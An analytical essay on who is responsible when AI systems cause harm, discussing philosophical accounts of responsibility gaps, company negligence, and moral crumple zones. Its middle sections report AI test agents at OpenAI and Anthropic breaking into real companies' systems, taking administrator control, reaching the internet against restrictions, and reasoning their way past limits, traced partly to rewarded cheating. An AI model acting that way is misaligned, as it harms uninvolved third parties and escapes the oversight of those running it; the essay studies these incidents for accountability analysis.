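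Many people and organisations contribute to what a self-driving car does. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) lists a driver, a car manufacturer, a software company, a machine learning company, other drivers whose trips supply the data, a standards agency, a traffic regulator and a licensing body. Similarly, a developer trains an AI agent, a deployer connects it to its tools and a user sets its goal, but none of them chose the step that did the damage. An article on AIhub adds that these systems act faster than people can intervene.

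*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the responsibility gap in AI is only the problem of many hands or, if we accept that groups can be responsible, a problem about collective agency. This is right about many real cases, and probably about much of the hospital case. It is less convincing when a programmer builds an agent alone and runs it on her own computer, and it harms a neighbour in a way she could not have foreseen. Matthias's question still arises there, even though only one person is involved.

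### Responsibility without fault

In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi (2016) examines harms that result from many small actions by people, programs or both, where no single action is wrong in itself. Nobody intended the harm, so nobody is responsible for it if responsibility depends only on intention. Floridi proposes holding everyone who helped cause the harm fully responsible by default, whatever they intended, instead of looking for a guilty person. The network of people and programs then changes its behaviour, and the process repeats until the results are acceptable.

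He takes the idea partly from the way engineers train neural networks, using an error in the output to adjust connections throughout the network. It also resembles strict liability, the legal rule that makes someone pay for damage even if she was not at fault. Everyone has to know the rule beforehand, and know that the others know it, so that they have a reason to restrain themselves and each other.

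Two Dutch cases show how full responsibility might work within a group. Traffic rules allowed two cyclists to ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the Dutch Supreme Court held all three cyclists riding abreast fully responsible, including the two who were there first, because any of them could easily have ended the violation. Boats on the river Merwede could moor up to three abreast. When a fourth joined them, the court ruled in 1931 that only the fourth was responsible, because it was much harder for the other three to move. Each person is therefore fully responsible by default, but can escape that responsibility.

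In the hospital case, the developer, the managers and the nurse would all start out fully responsible for the man's death. The nurse could then argue that she was more like the moored boats than the cyclists, because it was hard to know when to press "reject", even though pressing it was easy.

Floridi takes seriously the objection that this is unfair. He admits that some of the unfairness is simply tragic, because a person may be responsible for something she could not have prevented. To the rest of the objection, he replies that people are warned in advance and that the purpose is to prevent harm, not to blame or punish. But this means that he and Matthias are partly talking about different things, since Matthias asks who deserves blame for the harm and Floridi gives people a reason to avoid it. A hospital could adopt Floridi's rule and benefit from it even if nobody there deserved blame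 for the man's death. Floridi acknowledges that the rule may also make people too cautious. Some cyclists, for example, might stop riding in pairs altogether.

### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four responsibility gaps with different causes. They think writers like Matthias and Sparrow have looked at only one kind of responsibility.

| Gap | What is missing | Where it comes from | Example |
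|---|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for a wrong | Many contributors, together with systems that are opaque and hard to predict | An avoidable crash of a self-driving car that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their actions to one another | Opaque models, complex chains of decisions and trade secrets | A doctor who cannot tell a patient the reasons for her diagnosis |
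| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to citizens | Power moves from officials to programmers and data analysts, often at private companies | Contractors who could not or would not say why a US state's welfare system had failed |
| Active responsibility | People who see their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to act on it | Unclear professional roles, poor training and pressure from employers | A manager who sincerely believes that her product's effects on users' privacy are not her concern |

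The first three concern what people owe after something has gone wrong, and active responsibility concerns what they should do beforehand. All four gaps may exist at the hospital. Nobody there clearly deserves blame, and the nurse cannot explain her own approval. If the hospital is public, citizens may not get an explanation from the company that built the agent. The managers may never have thought it was their job to ask how often the agent ranked patients too low.

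The list is useful because a remedy for one gap can leave another open. If the developer worked out why the agent moved the man, his family would have their explanation but might still have nobody to blame. Da Silva, however, thinks that calling all four problems "responsibility gaps" invites confusion, because solving the other three would not remove the mismatch between the responsibility that seems called for and what anyone actually bears. One gap can also contribute to another. Managers who never saw testing the agent as their duty did not learn about its mistakes, and can now say that they didn't know.

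### A theorem about accountability

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to prove mathematically that in some groups of people and AI agents, no acceptable way of assigning responsibility exists. In their model, a "single-locus" accountability framework divides responsibility for each type of outcome into shares and gives the shares to individual members of the group, who may be people or AI agents. They require it to satisfy four axioms:

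- **Attributability:** only those who causally affected the outcome get a share.
- **Foreseeability Bound:** nobody's share is larger than the probability of the outcome, given what she did and what she knew at the time.
- **Non-Vacuity:** at least one member gets more than a trivial share.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to exactly 1, so that no responsibility is left over.

The theorem concerns groups with a feedback loop that includes people and machines. For example, a diagnostic program might pass its results to a treatment program, which advises a doctor, whose notes go back to the diagnostic program. Some outcomes depend only on these three, so by Attributability nobody else can have a share of the responsibility for them.

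For each AI agent, Tibebu and Shemtaga multiply two numbers between 0 and 1, one measuring how often the agent acts outside what its supervisor would approve and the other how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The lowest product in the loop, Λ, limits how well each member can foresee the outcome, because none can give it a probability above 1 − Λ. If Λ is 0.7, each of the three members can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility. Together they can bear at most 0.9, which leaves at least a tenth unassigned and violates Completeness.

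The general threshold is 1 − 1/|C_min|, where |C_min| is the number of members in the smallest loop with at least one person and one AI agent. It is 0.5 for a loop of two, about 0.667 for a loop of three and 0.9 for a loop of ten. When Λ is above the threshold, no framework satisfies all the axioms. Extra audits don't help, and greater transparency helps only if it lowers Λ.

Tibebu and Shemtaga open with a case in which an AI system reallocates ventilators against doctors' instructions and a patient dies. Yet in their simplified model of this case, Λ is only 0.175, far below the threshold of 0.667, so by their test an acceptable framework exists. A model of financial trading comes close, at 0.621, and exceeds the threshold only when they make the trading agents more autonomous. The theorem may not apply to the hospital case, because there is no loop if the agent ignores the nurse's clicks.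 If it adapts to them, there is a loop of two and the threshold is 0.5.

The contradiction depends on Completeness, since without it a framework can leave some responsibility unassigned. But the debate is about whether some responsibility must remain unassigned. Tibebu and Shemtaga defend the axiom by appealing to tort law, a theory of causation in law and work on public institutions, where a harm that nobody answers for is a failure. These are reasons for wanting someone to be accountable or liable, but they do not show that someone always deserves blame. A weaker axiom, which requires only that the shares add up to some fixed fraction, raises the threshold but does not remove it. With a fraction of one half, the threshold for a loop of three rises to about 0.833.

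The Foreseeability Bound is even harder to accept as a claim about blame. Suppose a man loads one of a revolver's six chambers, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger. If the stranger dies, then under the axiom he bears at most a sixth of the responsibility, because the chance of death was one in six. Almost everyone would call him fully responsible. Dan, the drunk driver from earlier, would bear an even smaller share, since most drunk drivers get home without killing anyone.

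The single-locus assumption is also problematic. Shares of blame do not have to add up to 1, as in the earlier example of two people planning a murder. Tibebu and Shemtaga agree that assigning responsibility to coalitions could restore full allocation, and that the impossibility disappears if it is enough for the group as a whole to have caused the outcome.

In another respect, their threshold may be too generous, because it lets AI agents hold shares of responsibility. In the medical model, the doctor in the loop can hold a share of at most 0.825. If only people can be responsible, as the European Group on Ethics held, then some responsibility remains unassigned even though Λ is far below the threshold. Their proof that an acceptable framework always exists below the threshold also assumes that the members' foresight adds up to at least 1, a condition that three people with little foresight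 would not meet.

Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups and found no exceptions. But they calculated the leftover responsibility from the theorem's own formula, so this result was almost guaranteed. They say these experiments check only whether the model is internally consistent. Nobody has yet measured how many real systems lie above the threshold. Their proof shows that certain demands conflict in certain groups. A person who already doubts that all responsibility must go to somebody can accept the proof without changing their mind.

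### Is there really a gap?

A harm for which nobody is to blame is not always a responsibility gap. When a storm destroys a house despite every reasonable precaution, nobody thinks someone should be held responsible. Da Silva reports a test by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich: there is a gap if something with only minimal agency does a thing, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been. The hospital case meets the last condition, because people would blame a clerk who moved a man with stomach pain down eight places and could not say why. Whether nobody is responsible remains in dispute.

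Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace the disagreement to an older one about whether we hold people responsible because they are responsible, or they are responsible because of how we hold one another to account. Sparrow takes the first view and looks for someone with the right capacities, such as control. Tigard takes the second view, which goes back to Strawson, and points out that our practices of holding people responsible are flexible and include much besides blame. If we can't fairly blame anyone for what a machine did, we can still ask someone to answer for it and give reasons.

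This is a helpful reminder, but Da Silva replies that having someone to answer for a harm does not mean having someone to blame for it. The hospital's director can explain why she bought the agent, but no one can explain why it moved the man, so even the demand for reasons is only partly met. Practices can also be mistaken. Oimann and Tollon note that if most people began to blame toddlers for their actions, it would be absurd to conclude that toddlers had become responsible. Defenders of the Strawsonian view usually say that blame must also be fitting. But whether blame is fitting seems likely to depend on control and knowledge, which would bring back Matthias's problem.

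Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue that the real problem is a gap in control. A harm is either a blameless accident, in which case no blame is missing, or somebody behind the machine is indirectly to blame. They think we should worry about machines that are not controlled well enough to keep their risks morally acceptable. In a related argument, reported by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI to bridges, which society accepts even though they sometimes collapse when everyone has taken reasonable care.

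Focusing on risk rather than blame has a clear advantage, because engineers and regulators can reduce a risk before anyone dies. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that people know roughly what reasonable care means for a bridge, while they are still arguing about what it means for AI. The ferry disaster raises another doubt. The company took a plainly unacceptable risk, yet the courts could not find any individual seriously enough at fault. So even when a lack of control is found, there may still be no one to blame.

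The most effective objection to Matthias is that people can be responsible for a harm that was unpredictable in detail but foreseeable in kind, as Jeff's cruelty as a manager was. In Himmelreich's version, which Oimann and Tollon describe, a commander who cannot control whether an autonomous weapon does a particular harm still controls the risk of it, because she decides whether to use the weapon.

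Matthias considered a similar objection. He wrote that we may know that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly, but this statistic is no guarantee against errors and so does not help to settle who is responsible. This reply fails because people can be responsible for taking a risk even without such a guarantee. A manufacturer that knows that three lifts in a hundred perform badly knows something important about the risk of selling them.

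The objection makes the gap much smaller but does not close it. Some systems may fail in entirely new kinds of ways that careful testing would not have revealed. People can also foresee a harm without doing wrong. Suppose the hospital had found in its tests that the agent ranked one patient in ten thousand dangerously low, and that human clerks made the same mistake twice as often. Its managers would have foreseen a death like this one, but they would probably still have been right to use the agent.

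## Are the companies that build and deploy it responsible?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI's staff did not realise that the agents had done so until about a week later. OpenAI both built the models and ran the test so, unlike in the hospital case, responsibility does not have to be divided between a developer and a deployer. OpenAI has published a good deal about what its staff knew and when.

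### What OpenAI's staff knew

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that measure how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it deliberately ran them without the safeguards it uses in its products. A research model that the company never meant to release did most of the damage. No model had solved 198 of the exercises, and some may be impossible. Agents looked for answers outside the test and inferred that Hugging Face might have them. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code. This did not improve their scores. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents already had the correct answer but misunderstood how the test would be marked and carried on.

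In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented and the test environment "highly isolated", and mentioned no earlier warnings. It disclosed several in a second account and a technical report, both published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and saw agents reaching the internet, against the company's restrictions | Nobody shut the agents down |
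| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service | They took the service offline and spent two days fixing weaknesses |
| 7 July | The hacking tests were ready to run again | Staff restarted them |
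| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody noticed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it | The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | They stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

Staff found one more version of the research model still running on 29 July and shut it down.

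In the August post, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report published the same day, it wrote only that they "could have". The difference matters for blame because a person who could have known something is at fault for missing it only if she should have known it.

None of these documents names anyone who made the decisions. OpenAI wrote that its board-level Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review and that teams reported to executive leadership. Two days after the first disclosure, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that the company was still investigating. Fortune (2026) reported that he dodged their questions.

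### The investigations

Fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI on 4 August to preserve its records, according to *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026). Alabama issued a subpoena later that month over what *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026) called a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". California then issued its own subpoena, according to *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (CBS News). On 2 November, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported that Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure a year earlier, had also issued a subpoena.

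Senator Josh Hawley opened a Senate subcommittee investigation of OpenAI in September, citing "new, disturbing evidence", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote in a letter (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026) that the agents had done more to evade OpenAI's safeguards than the company had disclosed. The Office of Representative Casar asked OpenAI about possible negligence, and Casar later called the company's answer insufficient because it had not released the agents' logs.

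The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is conducting a broader investigation of OpenAI, its competitor Anthropic and other AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026).

These inquiries were still open at the start of November, so most of the public evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how people judge it.

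### Anthropic's "reckless" models

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched its own records. On 30 July it reported three break-ins in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and it later found a fourth, from January. In each case a Claude model was doing a hacking exercise against an invented target. It had been told it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left it connected. An outside contractor, Irregular, made the error in the first three cases reported. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Irregular also wrongly gave a Meta model internet access in a test that ended in a break-in.

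In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library that programmers install code from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. It withdrew that interpretation in September and now attributes the incidents partly to "biased reasoning", interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and to "recklessness", a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm. Researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original record, adding stronger hints that the systems were real. The model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another Claude model stopped its attack once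 it concluded that its target was real, but it carried on in most re-runs.

A reckless person, in the ordinary sense, knows about a risk and takes it without good reason. Anthropic uses "reckless" to describe a pattern of behaviour, which leaves open whether a model can deserve blame. Calling a model reckless doesn't excuse Anthropic. The company chose the contractor whose set-up may have been at fault, and could have checked its work. It also trained the model, which may have been at fault too, and had already reported milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier models.

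Anthropic could not find a single cause of the biased reasoning in its training, so it is hard to trace the behaviour to a particular training decision. The failure to check the internet connection is easier to assess, and Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

### What a company has to foresee

A tracing argument against OpenAI would work like the one against Dan, the drunk driver. OpenAI's staff did not control what the agents did at Hugging Face, but they decided to train persistent models, to test them without the usual safeguards and to restart the tests on 7 July. The company is to blame for the break-in only if its staff could have foreseen something like it when they made those decisions.

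OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". The agents used security flaws that nobody knew about, and the company calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. So nobody could have predicted the exact attack. Foreseeing the kind of harm may be enough for moral responsibility, as with Jeff, the cruel manager, but then there has to be a limit on how broadly that kind is defined.

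Courts have dealt with a similar problem. In Edinburgh in 1958, workmen left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in while two boys were playing there, and an explosion badly burned one of them. The explosion was unforeseeable, but in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) the House of Lords held that it was enough for liability that a lamp could foreseeably burn a child.

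A well-known example from legal theory suggests a limit on blame for unforeseen harm. A man hands a loaded pistol to a small child, who drops it on another child's foot and breaks a toe. Handing over the pistol was wrong only because the child might shoot someone, and the broken toe had nothing to do with that danger. On this view, people are to blame for an unforeseen harm only if it is the kind of harm whose risk made their earlier conduct wrong.

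This is a better standard than whether a harm was foreseeable under some description. The obvious danger of running hacking agents without safeguards is that they will hack something outside the test, and they did. If the computers had overheated and burned down the building, the missing safeguards would have been irrelevant. The death in the hospital case was also the obvious danger.

How much OpenAI could have foreseen also depends on the date. In early May, its staff knew that models often cheat on tests, a problem researchers had studied for a decade, but they had tested the isolated environment and had some reason to trust it. By 7 July, agents had reached the internet against the rules and taken over an internal service, so it was easy to foresee that they might enter someone else's systems next. The restart is therefore the hardest decision to excuse, if the people who made it knew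 about the earlier events.

### A company at fault without a guilty employee

In June, the staff who answered the alert understood that agents were using an internal service as a message board. But OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the board or see why it mattered.

Suppose each person acted reasonably on what she knew. The team in May saw some odd behaviour and had no rule telling them whom to inform. The engineer on call in June saw a single alert. The manager in July saw a security breach, had it repaired and restarted the tests. It is not publicly known whether this happened, but if it did, no individual knew enough to be blameworthy for the restart. But together, OpenAI's staff had all the necessary information.

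The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a company can be a moral agent in its own right, because it has procedures that turn the contributions of many people into decisions of the company. In 2007 Philip Pettit proposed three conditions for holding a group responsible. The group must face a choice between better and worse options, be able to judge them on the evidence available to it, and have enough control to act on its judgement. OpenAI seems to meet all three. It could have stopped the tests, its staff had the evidence, and it had the authority to set rules for passing that evidence on. On this account the company is to blame for organising itself so badly that what its staff knew did not reach the people who made the decisions.

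Pettit also argues that if only individuals could be responsible, people could avoid blame for dangerous projects by dividing the work so that nobody knew enough to be at fault.

Manuel Velasquez objected in 1983 that a company acts only through its members, so blaming the company mainly helps the guilty members hide. His objection has some merit. After the incident, OpenAI promised clearer rules about when staff must report a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a test. An executive could presumably have introduced those rules earlier, and if she should have seen the need for them, she is personally to blame.

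But an inquiry cannot always trace the fault to an executive. She may have arrived a month before, or inherited rules that had worked well for years with weaker models. The inquiry should look for responsible individuals first, but if it finds none, it should not assume that the company is innocent.

Others object that blaming a company is pointless because it cannot feel guilt, and any penalty falls on shareholders and employees who did nothing wrong. This is a good reason to be careful about penalties, but it is less persuasive as a reason not to blame companies. People also use blame to demand that a wrongdoer admit the wrong and change, and a company can do both whether or not it feels guilt. Whether similar reasoning could make an AI agent responsible is a separate question, because a company consists of people who can respond to moral criticism on its behalf.

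### Negligence, and risks that others did not accept

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and it does not require any intention to do harm. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand suggested a test that courts and economists still discuss. Someone is negligent if she omits a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of the harm, *P*, multiplied by its size, *L*:

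*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose that keeping the hacking tests off for two more weeks would have cost OpenAI $1 million, and that a break-in at another company would have done $50 million of damage. By Hand's test, OpenAI should have waited if the chance of a break-in was above 2%. These figures are invented, and nobody knew the real probability, but after the events of 5 July it would have been hard to be confident that it was below 2%.

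OpenAI could also have monitored these tests. It already had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, and it used this on most of its internal coding agents. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That somewhat overstates what it could have done at the time, because it later improved the monitors with the incident in mind. OpenAI switched off the safeguards that block dangerous actions because they would have hidden what the models could do, but this doesn't explain the lack of monitoring, since software that only watches would have hidden much less.

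Hand also rejected the defence that a company was no more careless than its competitors. Someone might offer that defence for OpenAI, since Anthropic's and Meta's models also broke into real systems during tests. In 1932 Hand considered tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios, but he held that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

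Hand's formula compares total costs, regardless of who bears them. If a company saves $1 million by exposing a stranger to an expected loss of $900,000, it passes the test, although the stranger gets nothing in return. Hugging Face and its users were in roughly this position. They had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's experiment and did not know it was happening.

Imposing a risk on people without their consent can't always be wrong, or nobody could drive a car. The legal scholar George Fletcher pointed out in 1972 that drivers expose one another to similar risks, which makes driving fair in a way that keeping a dangerous animal next to a neighbour's garden is not. Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, has proposed that exposing people to a risk is acceptable if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage.

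OpenAI could appeal to Hansson's idea. It runs such tests to decide which safeguards its models need before release, and everybody with a computer benefits, including Hugging Face. These benefits justify testing, but they hardly justify weak containment, because better containment would have preserved almost all of them. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, later said he was grateful for OpenAI's collaboration. His gratitude may affect what OpenAI owes his company now, but it does not amount to consent beforehand.

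If the wrong lies in imposing the risk, restarting the tests on 7 July would have been just as wrong had the agents found nothing and gone no further. Many companies may have taken similar risks without anyone hearing of it. The break-in gives Hugging Face a claim to compensation and the public a reason to investigate, but it does not make the decision to restart any worse.

In the hospital case, patients accept many risks by coming for treatment, but few would expect an AI agent to decide how long they wait. The managers can still defend using one if it makes the wait safer for the patients it ranks. They also have to defend how many changes the nurse would have to check, because they chose that number. Showing that the developer sold them a good product is not enough to justify it.

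### When the company took every reasonable care

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare AI to bridges in "Just War and Robots' Killings" (2016), a reply to Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons. Engineers build a bridge to a level of reliability that society has decided to accept, without promising that it cannot fail. If it falls, the builders are to blame if they missed that level, and the regulators are to blame if they set it too low. But if the level was justified and the bridge met it, the collapse is an accident for which nobody is to blame.

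For weapons, Simpson and Müller hold that the level is justified only if the weapons distribute risk fairly among the people they endanger. Fairness matters in medicine too. Suppose the hospital's agent makes half as many dangerous mistakes as human clerks did, but most of them affect patients who speak little English. The average patient is safer, yet those patients could reasonably complain that the hospital had made everyone else safer at their expense.

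On this view, if the agent meets a fair standard and the developer and the hospital took all reasonable care, the man's death is a blameless accident and leaves no responsibility gap. This seems right, and people already accept the same about some deaths in surgery.

The view is harder to apply to new AI systems because, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object, people have not settled what reasonable care means for them. An AI company may replace its model within months, before anyone has learned how often it goes wrong. No public standard set how securely a company must contain hacking agents either, so OpenAI in effect decided for itself how much risk Hugging Face would bear. Simpson and Müller conclude that the public is responsible for regulating the design and manufacture of autonomous weapons, and their reasoning applies to these tests too.

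A company can also meet a general standard and still be at fault in a particular case. Suppose an engineer at the hospital's supplier noticed that the agent often misjudged stomach pain, and her manager told her to ignore it because the overall error rate was below the limit. The product would meet the standard, but the manager would be to blame for ignoring a specific danger he knew about and could have fixed.

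### What a blameless maker still owes

In his essay "Moral Luck", the philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. Onlookers will feel regret, but the driver will feel something different, which Williams called agent-regret, because he was the one who did it. People rightly tell the driver he was not to blame, but they would think less of him if he agreed at once and drove on. He may want to do something for the family, even though he knows nothing could make up for their loss.

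*Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) builds on this case to explain what the makers of autonomous systems owe when they are not to blame. Its main example is a child at a family dinner who pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents did not do it, but they should apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, they would seem not to understand what being a parent involves.

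Goetze calls the parents "morally entangled" with what the child did. Because they raised the child, it is unclear where their own agency ends and the child's begins. That gives them reasons to take on some of the duties a guilty person would have. These reasons are stronger when the relationship is more central to someone's identity, so parents owe more for what their children do than citizens owe for what their country does.

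Goetze thinks an AI system's behaviour reflects the intentions of the computing professionals who train it, even when they did not foresee that behaviour, because they choose the training data, decide what to reward and judge when training is finished. If the system does harm, he thinks they should apologise, help the victims understand what happened, offer compensation where possible and fix the system. He also thinks they may take some of the credit when it does good.

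This explains why it would be wrong for the hospital's supplier to send the man's family only a test report showing that it did everything correctly. It also has an advantage over just making the company pay, since an insurer can pay without anyone facing the family.

A weakness of Goetze's account is that it relies on uncertainty about where a person's agency ends, which a thorough inquiry might remove. If the inquiry showed that an engineer's work had nothing to do with the fault, her reason to apologise would seem to shrink. Goetze could reply that the boundary is often vague, not just unknown. That is plausible for parents, who shape a child over many years, but less so for an engineer who wrote one small part of a large system.

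Goetze also places much of the burden on computing professionals, because they are best placed to anticipate harm. But in a large company they may have little power over what it tests or releases. An engineer who advised against a launch could end up apologising for it while the executives who overruled her say nothing. He does extend the duty to others who authorise and deploy a system, and it would be fairer to start with them. Agent-regret, as Williams describes it, is also a feeling an individual has about something she did herself. A company can publish an apology and pay compensation, but it is doubtful that it can regret anything in this sense.

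Another danger is that a company will "take responsibility" in Goetze's sense to avoid questions about blame. OpenAI wrote in August that the incident "should never have occurred" and described many improvements, but did not say who had decided to restart the tests. A blameless maker might have responded in much the same way. Goetze's duties are therefore the ones that remain after an inquiry has looked for fault and found none, and OpenAI's inquiries have not reached that point.

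### Did the agents go "rogue"?

Many reports of the Hugging Face incident describe the agents as "rogue", and OpenAI calls their behaviour "misaligned", meaning that it departed from what the company intended. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that such words help the company. An investigator who starts by asking why the model misbehaved will soon be studying a new scientific mystery, and may neglect ordinary questions about who approved what. They count 64 days between the first warning in May and the shutdown of the last model in July, and describe the incident as a series of conventional safeguard failures. In their view, the agents' outputs are "simply the result of processes and decisions made by humans".

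The last claim is too strong. Nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face, and the records suggest that some agents considered the limits of their task. One agent noted that its instructions concerned the assigned target and that using Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". Others found the same message board, called what was happening unethical and refused to join in. Management's decisions do not explain why one agent took part and another refused. Nguyen and colleagues also see no evidence that the agents were uncontrollable. Staff could switch them off, but the repairs of early July failed to contain them for even a week.

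It is less clear that the agents disobeyed explicit orders. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not specify in its instructions which systems were part of the exercise, and one of its models attacked a real company partly because the company had the same name as the invented target. In such cases the model went against the task's evident purpose, but nobody had forbidden what it did.

Even if the agents did act against instructions, this doesn't excuse the company. If a dog ignores its owner's call and bites a child, the owner may still be to blame for letting it off the lead after it bit someone the week before. OpenAI's own explanation of the misalignment also points to its decisions. It found that the research model had received rewards during training for cheating and for probing systems it was not supposed to touch, and that this behaviour became more common as training went on. The word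 "misaligned" is therefore useful as long as it prompts someone to ask how the model became misaligned. "Rogue" is less useful because it suggests that the training had worked and the agents broke away from it.

So far, the vocabulary does not seem to have protected OpenAI much. Blumenthal wrote of "rogue operations" but, in the same letter, demanded answers from the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nguyen and colleagues are still right about where to begin, because an investigator can find out who restarted the tests on 7 July and what they had been told, even if nobody ever fully explains why the agents attacked Hugging Face.

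## Are the people who use or supervise it responsible?

Nobody was watching OpenAI's agents when they broke into Hugging Face, so questions about blame went straight to OpenAI. Many autonomous systems have a person supervising them, like the nurse in the hospital case, or a user who sets a goal and lets the system decide how to reach it. These people are usually closer to the harm than the developer is, and an inquiry can easily identify them, but they often had less control than their position suggests.

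### Moral crumple zones

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, but who had limited control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest person. Elish had presented an earlier version of the paper in 2015, and the European Group on Ethics borrowed the phrase in 2018.

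Her idea grew out of research on lawsuits over aircraft autopilots, but her first example comes from nuclear power. In March 1979 a valve jammed open at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away from the reactor. As alarms went off around them, the operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off the backup pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. The operators had made things worse, but the control room had no direct gauge for the water, and the tank they used to judge the level stayed full throughout. Managers had also kept the reactor running despite knowing for weeks about the clogging that started the accident.

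Elish's other main case is Air France Flight 447, which was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in June 2009 when ice blocked its airspeed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, and two fairly junior pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. It hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. The design made recovery harder. The nose rose so far that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, which then came back each time a pilot began to correct the mistake. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft.

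American news reports concentrated on the pilots, and Elish thinks US rules encourage this. Under those rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the two then fail to work together, only the pilot can count as having failed.

On 21 May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter over the 2009 Atlantic crash, as DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) reports. The court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible", according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026). A lower court had cleared both in 2023, and the legal battle is expected to continue, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026).

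The ruling goes further than Elish, who thinks the pilots at first had enough time and knowledge to recover from the stall and objects only to treating their mistake as the whole explanation. But the ruling fits her prediction that moral crumple zones form soon after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has investigated it properly. She contrasts such cases with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. By the time the public learned of the accidents, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer, and the technicians escaped blame.

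### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Uber paid her to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again about one second before it. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's control tablet, but the tablet's data showed she had not used it. Streetlights lit the road and nothing blocked her view. An attentive driver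 would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

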